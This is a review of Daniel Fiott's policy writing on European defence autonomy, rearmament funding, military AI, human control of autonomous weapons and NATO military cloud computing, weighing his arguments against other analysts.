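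That November, he developed the argument in *More Money, More Dependence?* (Fiott, 2025), a policy brief for the Foundation for European Progressive Studies, a political foundation in Brussels. He cites an estimate by the EU's defence commissioner that Europeans will invest about €6.8 trillion in defence by 2035. Fiott fears that governments will spend much of the new money on ready-made foreign equipment, or on national programmes that duplicate each other. Either could leave them cooperating less than before.

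The make-up of the €800 billion helps to explain his concern. About €650 billion is the Commission's estimate of what governments will add to their own defence budgets between 2025 and 2028, once the EU relaxes its debt rules for defence. They can spend this at home or in the United States. The other €150 billion is loans from a new EU facility, Security Action for Europe (SAFE), which governments can repay over 45 years. Each purchase made with these loans normally has to involve at least two countries. Nineteen governments had asked for loans by the time Fiott wrote.

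Fiott has the most confidence in EDIP, the EU's defence industry programme, because he considers it the only EU instrument that ensures cross-border cooperation, a preference for European products and less technological dependence. But its budget for 2025 to 2027 is €1.5 billion, a hundredth of the SAFE loans. He wants more than €100 billion for it in the next EU budget, for 2028 to 2034. The Commission has requested €131 billion for defence, security and space together, so his proposal for EDIP alone would use more than three-quarters of that.

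His other proposals cost less. He would make SAFE loans depend on firm plans for joint purchases, concentrate EDIP on a few flagship projects, and have the EU's annual defence review monitor how governments use the relaxed debt rules. He also wants a permanent structure to bring governments, EU institutions and industry together, because it is unclear who would run a flagship project. If governments placed one under PESCO, they would expect to decide unanimously, whereas EDIP money would give the Commission a much larger role. He complains that governments want EU funds for defence but also want to limit the Commission's power. He described much the same behaviour in his 2019 book, but he now treats it as a problem to solve.

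There is good evidence that dependence has grown, though how much is uncertain. Fiott cites a Commission figure that 80% of member states' defence investment since 2022 has gone to suppliers outside the EU. This is hard to reconcile with Santopinto's finding that most contracts go to domestic suppliers, unless a few very large foreign orders account for most of the money. In a separate study, *Europe's dependence on US foreign military sales*, Mejino-López and Wolff (2025) compiled every notification since 2008 under the programme through which the US government sells arms to other governments, and found a substantial rise in European purchases over the previous four years. Notifications do not always lead to sales, but they show what European governments have been trying to buy.

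In 2018 Fiott argued that a full account of industrial autonomy should cover intellectual property, export controls, supply chains and political permission to use a weapon. By those standards, the owner of a European missile with one essential American component may have less autonomy than the share of money spent in Europe suggests.

In March 2026 he returned to rearmament in "Europe's Rearmament Dilemmas", an article for *Current History*. It starts from the premise that Europe has entered "a profound rearmament cycle", according to CSDS's *Other Publications*. *EU Defense Plans* (2026), from the Spanish research foundation Funcas, describes a dilemma of this kind, which it calls the "rearmament paradox". The EU wants to spend more, rearm quickly and become autonomous, but governments in a hurry buy what is already available, often from the United States, and that equipment then needs American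 parts and updates for decades.

### Too much autonomy or too little

Some critics think the EU should stop pursuing autonomy as a separate goal. The Martens Centre's *Strategic Autonomy* (2019) argues that almost two decades of effort had failed to give the EU the means to stabilise its neighbourhood without relying unduly on the United States, and recommends a stronger relationship between the EU and NATO instead. Fiott's 2018 brief contains a partial answer. The EU had launched 34 missions and operations since 2003, and had largely decided on, commanded and equipped them itself. But it was autonomous mainly in small operations. In 2017 its members had just over 1,300 military personnel in CSDP missions, compared with more than 10,000 in NATO ones.

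Fiott argues that Europe often does not have to choose between autonomy and NATO. Autonomy understood as responsibility works largely through the alliance, and in the Chaillot Paper he endorses the view that the European Defence Fund (EDF) and Permanent Structured Cooperation (PESCO) can take some of the military burden off the United States.

Tsiporah Fried, writing for the Hudson Institute in Washington in 2026, raises a more difficult objection. Fried thinks that European autonomy is achievable but that Europe cannot fully replace American support forces in time, and puts the window for action at roughly 2026 to 2032. Fiott also told CEPA's *How long before Europe alone can fight Russia* that Europe "is today unprepared for US abandonment", but his *Europe's New Reality* maintained that Europeans could rearm and stay united if they truly wanted to. That argument addresses political will,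 but even determined governments need years to develop satellites or air defences. His preference for joint European programmes makes the timing harder, since buying American equipment is often quicker.

In *From strategic autonomy to strategic sovereignty*, Frédéric Mauro, a lawyer and associate researcher at IRIS, criticised the EU from the other side. He complained that a draft of the Strategic Compass, which Fiott reportedly helped to write, mentioned strategic autonomy only once and paired it with the ability to work with partners, which Mauro called a "diplomatic oxymoron". Fiott had cited earlier work by Mauro in 2018 when he explained why supporters of emancipation found hedging inadequate. Fiott replied to them that the EU lacked the forces and the shared strategic culture for emancipation, and that its governments did not agree on wanting it. He did not rule it out, however, and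 called its burdens "perhaps imperative".

Fiott's spectrum does not fully answer one good argument for emancipation. Halving dependence is a real gain in industrial policy, but in a war, one missing American capability can stop an operation, as the fuel figures from Libya suggest, so being mostly autonomous may be of little use.

The EU's leaders have recently adopted stronger language. In a brief on the EU's planned security strategy, CSDS (2026) quotes a speech at the Munich Security Conference that defined "independence" as Europe's ability to defend its territory, economy, democracy and way of life at all times. This definition doesn't specify who makes the weapons or whether Americans help, so supporters of responsibility could accept it as easily as supporters of emancipation.

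## Writing on military technology and artificial intelligence

Fiott is concerned about European dependence in software as well as in fighter aircraft. Since 2016 he has written about American plans to use commercial technology in war, and about artificial intelligence (AI), quantum computing and cloud services in European defence. He asks what armed forces can do with these technologies, and whether Europeans can make them or must buy them from others. Little of this work is specifically about AI. His publication list of October 2025 has one title that names it, a brief from 2018, and in 2026 he added a study of AI in Belgian defence.

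### The Third Offset

In military planning, an "offset" is a technological lead that makes up for an opponent's advantage in numbers. The United States relied on nuclear weapons for this in the 1950s, and later on stealth aircraft and precision weapons. In November 2014 Chuck Hagel, then the US defence secretary, announced a Third Offset Strategy. Hasik (2018) described it in *Beyond the Third Offset* as largely a technology strategy focused on autonomous systems and AI.

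Fiott first wrote about the Pentagon's plan in *Europe and the Pentagon's Third Offset Strategy*, a 2016 article in the journal of the Royal United Services Institute in London. He thought the plan mattered for politics within NATO and for Europe's defence industry. In *A Revolution Too Far?* (2017), he argued that the United States might widen the technology gap within NATO by turning commercial technology into military power. Such a gap hampers joint operations, because a European ship that cannot receive data from American sensors adds little to them. The gap dated from the 1990s, when American forces adopted precision weapons and digital communications faster than most of their allies.

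Fiott did not assume that Europeans would follow the Americans this time. He thought the decision would depend on industrial as well as military and political considerations. For example, a government might want its forces to keep up with the Americans but fear that its own firms would lose orders to American ones.

Hasik doubted that autonomy and AI would give the United States a lasting advantage. If the technology comes from the commercial market, both rivals and allies can buy or copy it. The gap might then be smaller than Fiott feared, at least for governments willing to spend the money and reorganise their forces.

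In October 2018, Fiott argued in *America First, Third Offset Second?* that President Trump preferred funding existing capabilities to funding technological innovation. The German Marshall Fund's *The Future of Transatlantic Strategic Superiority* instead emphasises that the administration was still investing in defence innovation, although it had dropped the name "Third Offset". In November, Fiott himself described one such investment, Project Maven, which developed algorithms to help the US military interpret satellite and drone images. Two American regional commands were already using it.

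### The 2018 brief on AI

Fiott and Gustav Lindstrom wrote the brief *Artificial Intelligence* (2018) for the EUISS. They asked how AI could help the EU deal with threats and discussed its military and civilian uses in the CSDP. They also mentioned in passing that some pessimists expected AI to end modern society as people know it. The brief appeared four years before ChatGPT and is now mainly of historical interest.

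Fiott and Lindstrom called AI a "strategic enabler", meaning that it improves other capabilities and is not itself a weapon. They therefore preferred to speak of, for example, AI-enabled cyber defence or AI-supported supply chains. However, they thought AI differed from enablers such as fuel or electricity because it changes how people make decisions in a conflict. An AI system may, for example, recommend a convoy's route to its commander.

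They divided AI's possible uses in CSDP missions into detection, preparation and protection. For detection, the EU Satellite Centre was already using AI to find ships in satellite images and measure their length. An anti-piracy operation could add data from drones and other sensors to spot vessels behaving oddly. For preparation, software could rank planners' options by cost, staffing, effects on local people and likely casualties. For protection, software could monitor the EU's networks for unusual traffic that might reveal an intruder.

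Ship detection already existed, but most of the other uses were proposals. Ranking options would probably have been the hardest to achieve. Fiott and Lindstrom admitted that prediction is harder where data are scarce. The EU had run few missions, and in very different places, so a system could have learned little from them about the likely casualties of the next one.

They also tried to measure how well Europe was doing in AI. Figures on national investment were scarce, so they searched Scopus, a database of academic publications, for peer-reviewed articles with the keyword "Artificial Intelligence". Since 2008, researchers in the 28 countries then in the EU had published 19,051 of about 62,000 articles, or 30.7%, compared with 9,671 from China and 9,572 from the United States. Without the United Kingdom's 3,547 articles, the EU's share was about a quarter, still well ahead of the other two.

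Fiott and Lindstrom warned that the number of articles is not a reliable guide to investment or to how useful the research is for defence. Their search would also have missed work on machine learning that did not use their keyword. They also doubted whether Europeans were turning research into products. The European Patent Register listed just over 200 AI-related patents, many from manufacturers outside the EU, compared with more than 10,000 for automobile products.

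Later evidence supports those doubts. BCG, a consultancy, analysed some 250 million publications and found that over the past decade Europe had produced more of the most-cited papers than any other region in six of the nine fields that NATO calls emerging and disruptive technologies. But the defence experts it consulted ranked Europe third in the world in 18 of 19 military applications. Nikolaus Lang of BCG told Euronews (2026) that the United States was much further ahead in patents and deployment.

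Other parts of the brief are out of date. Fiott and Lindstrom wrote that AI systems could read data but had limited ability to interpret them, so a "gap between reading and reasoning" remained and humans had to do the interpreting. This was a fair description in 2018, but today's systems can interpret a report and reason about it in steps. *AI in Defence in Europe* (2026), an overview by the law firm CMS, describes how AI processes satellite images and supports intelligence analysis and battlefield decisions in the war in Ukraine.

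They reasonably expected most progress to come from civilian companies. They named Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft, all American, and concluded that defence ministries would have to build relationships with civilian firms and research institutes. In *The EU and crisis management in the age of technological disruption*, a post from his time at the EUISS, Fiott similarly described international organisations as "playing catch-up" with new technology.

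### Human control of weapons

Fiott and Lindstrom ended the brief with two warnings. If an AI system that identifies, tracks and targets people acts beyond the limits humans have set, it is unclear who is responsible, and the conflict may get worse. They raised similar ethical questions about facial recognition in civilian border missions. They also warned that terrorists and other non-state groups could obtain the same technology.

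They wrote that autonomous weapons could act indiscriminately and were unlikely to respect human dignity, and they cited a European Parliament resolution of September 2018 that called for "meaningful human control" over the critical functions of weapons. But they did not propose a rule about which decisions a person must always make. They expected humans to stay in control mainly because the technology was immature, but that safeguard disappears as the technology improves.

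Some of their examples show why a rule would have helped. They imagined vehicles carrying out rescues and evacuations without human supervision, which most people would probably accept if the vehicles were unarmed. They also suggested that AI-enabled loitering munitions, which circle an area until they find a target, could support troops in hostile places. An error by such a weapon could kill civilians, and the brief leaves open whether a soldier would have to approve each strike.

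The EUISS held two conferences on military AI in 2019. According to *Artificial Intelligence* (2019), its report on the June event in Brussels, panellists thought humans should remain "in the loop" to ensure responsible use and accountability. They also complained that the "killer robots" label hid more ordinary uses, such as search and rescue.

The November conference was about cooperation between the EU and NATO. EUISS's *The EU, NATO and Artificial Intelligence* reports that participants agreed governments should explore how existing international law applies to lethal autonomous weapons before considering new treaties. They disagreed about how far ethics should limit strategy, and some pointed out that other world powers largely ignored such concerns. Both reports are unsigned summaries of what participants said, so they are evidence of the debate at Fiott's institute, not of his own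 position.

Ulrike Franke, a researcher at the ECFR, argued in 2019 that Europeans thought too little about military AI. The brief and the conferences are partial counterexamples, but the brief also illustrates her point. Fiott and Lindstrom considered tasks such as border monitoring, counter-piracy and, most demanding of all, separating hostile forces. They hardly discussed how Europeans would fight a major power that was using AI against them. This was reasonable in a paper about the CSDP, which does not cover that kind of war, but military AI would matter most in such a war.

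### Digital strengths and weaknesses

By March 2020 Fiott largely shared this criticism. In *Digitalising Defence* (2020), he wrote that the EU had no strategy for understanding how its armed forces could use new digital technologies or counter an enemy's use of them. He also widened the subject from AI to digitalisation, by which he meant the combined advances in computing power, data and networks that change how armed forces work.

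He argued mainly that digital technology makes armed forces both more capable and more vulnerable. In 2009 the Conficker computer worm infected French naval systems and grounded Rafale fighter jets. Soldiers' smart watches can reveal where troops are, and a family photograph shared before a secret deployment can expose it.

Quantum computing was Fiott's more speculative example. Quantum communication may one day make messages extremely difficult to intercept remotely, but an enemy could respond by attacking the cables and buildings that carry them. China had already built a quantum link of almost 2,000 km between Beijing and Shanghai. Fiott thought most countries were decades away from anything similar, and noted that quantum computers needed cooling equipment at least the size of a van. His suggestion to run scenarios testing whether European forces could operate with analogue equipment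 alone was more immediately useful.

Fiott was also worried about cloud computing, in which users store and process data on a provider's computers. American companies held about 70% of the world market in 2019. He wrote that, in the most extreme case, this concentration could reduce armed forces' access to their own information.

This risk has since received much more attention. Euronews (2026) reported that Cori Crider, whose organisation FOTI had studied European militaries' reliance on American cloud companies, had warned that a US "kill switch" was no longer theoretical. Crider said that Microsoft had blocked the accounts of the International Criminal Court's chief prosecutor in 2025 after Trump imposed sanctions. Ukrainian media also reported that the American company Maxar had restricted Ukraine's access to satellite images when Washington paused intelligence sharing. Both cases suggest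 that a political decision in Washington can quickly affect a commercial service abroad, although neither involved an EU country's military cloud.

Fiott's proposals in 2020 were modest. He wanted governments to report on the digitalisation of their forces through existing EU reviews, and he suggested a common European space for defence data. He conceded that critics could accuse him of "beating around the bush". He also warned that without a strong political and financial commitment, EU countries could only hope to be "digital dwarfs". The Commission had asked for €13 billion for the European Defence Fund for 2021 to 2027, far more than the Fund's yearly calls are on course to provide.

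Calderaro and Blumfelde were more pessimistic than Fiott in 2022, doubting that the EU could achieve digital sovereignty in AI because it had no leading AI industry and no coherent defence strategy. Fiott also thought the gap between European rhetoric and reality was "far too large", but he wrote as if enough money and political commitment could close it. Public spending can pay for data centres and research fairly quickly, but it is less clear that it can create companies to compete with Google or Microsoft, and on that point Calderaro and Blumfelde have the stronger case.

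### NATO and the cloud

In July 2025 Fiott returned to cloud computing in *Counting on the Cloud?*, written with Antonio Calcara, who leads research on geopolitics and technology at CSDS. They argued that NATO should not neglect digital systems while its members hurried to buy ammunition and tanks (Fiott and Calcara, 2025). Cloud computing lets armed forces run AI on large amounts of data and share the results with each other. It can also help a state survive an attack. Early in Russia's full-scale invasion, Ukraine moved sensitive government data to commercial cloud providers as Russian forces attacked its infrastructure.

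Fiott and Calcara surveyed all 32 NATO members and found that at least 17 did not yet have a military cloud, though many of these used cloud services for particular tasks. They divided the allies into those that want a sovereign cloud and those more open to commercial providers. Türkiye is in the first group because it has asked a Turkish firm, Havelsan, to develop a fully sovereign system.

France is harder to classify because it wants a sovereign military cloud and relies on the French company Thales for it, but Thales has worked with Google on cloud services, and the government accepts foreign components as long as they are located in France. The French state therefore has physical control of the equipment but still needs a foreign supplier. Fiott and Calcara acknowledge that many of the military clouds under development in Europe involve large American companies, so these clouds are often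 only partly sovereign.

They also reported doubts about using the cloud in combat. The US Army has moved away from separate "tactical clouds", partly because it feared that soldiers would have to manage networks when they should be fighting. NATO members have also not fully agreed on standards for sharing sensitive data, so two allies with good clouds may still be unable to exchange classified information through them.

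Fiott and Calcara recommended connecting national and NATO clouds from several suppliers. They suggested learning from Federated Mission Networking, a scheme NATO's members agreed on in 2015 for aligning their procedures and technical systems on joint missions. They also wanted common security standards, and procurement rules that make it easier to use commercial providers.

Microsoft supported the paper, which VUB lists as a commissioned report. Fiott and Calcara disclose the support and state that the views are their own. They discuss European fears of depending on American providers and describe an apparent contradiction between technological sovereignty and the need to adopt cloud services quickly. However, none of their nine recommendations deals directly with what to do if a supplier or its government cuts off the service. Using several suppliers would limit the damage, though less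 so if all were American.

The cloud paper's emphasis differs from that of the 2020 brief, in which Fiott questioned how far Europe's militaries should depend on non-EU cloud providers. It is also in some tension with his warnings about foreign equipment in *More Money, More Dependence?*, published four months later. One explanation is that he was writing about NATO, where working with the Americans is part of the purpose. But the paper's funding is a reason to check its conclusions about commercial providers against other work.

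### Defence AI in Belgium

In March 2026, the Defense AI Observatory at Helmut Schmidt University, the German armed forces' university in Hamburg, published Fiott's *Controlled adaptation and integration: Defence AI in Belgium* as number 33 in its series. The university catalogues the study under a German project that is building a simulation environment to develop AI-based methods for very fast tactical decisions. In the 2025 survey, Fiott and Calcara had listed Belgium among the countries developing a military cloud, which Belgium expected to have ready by 2026.
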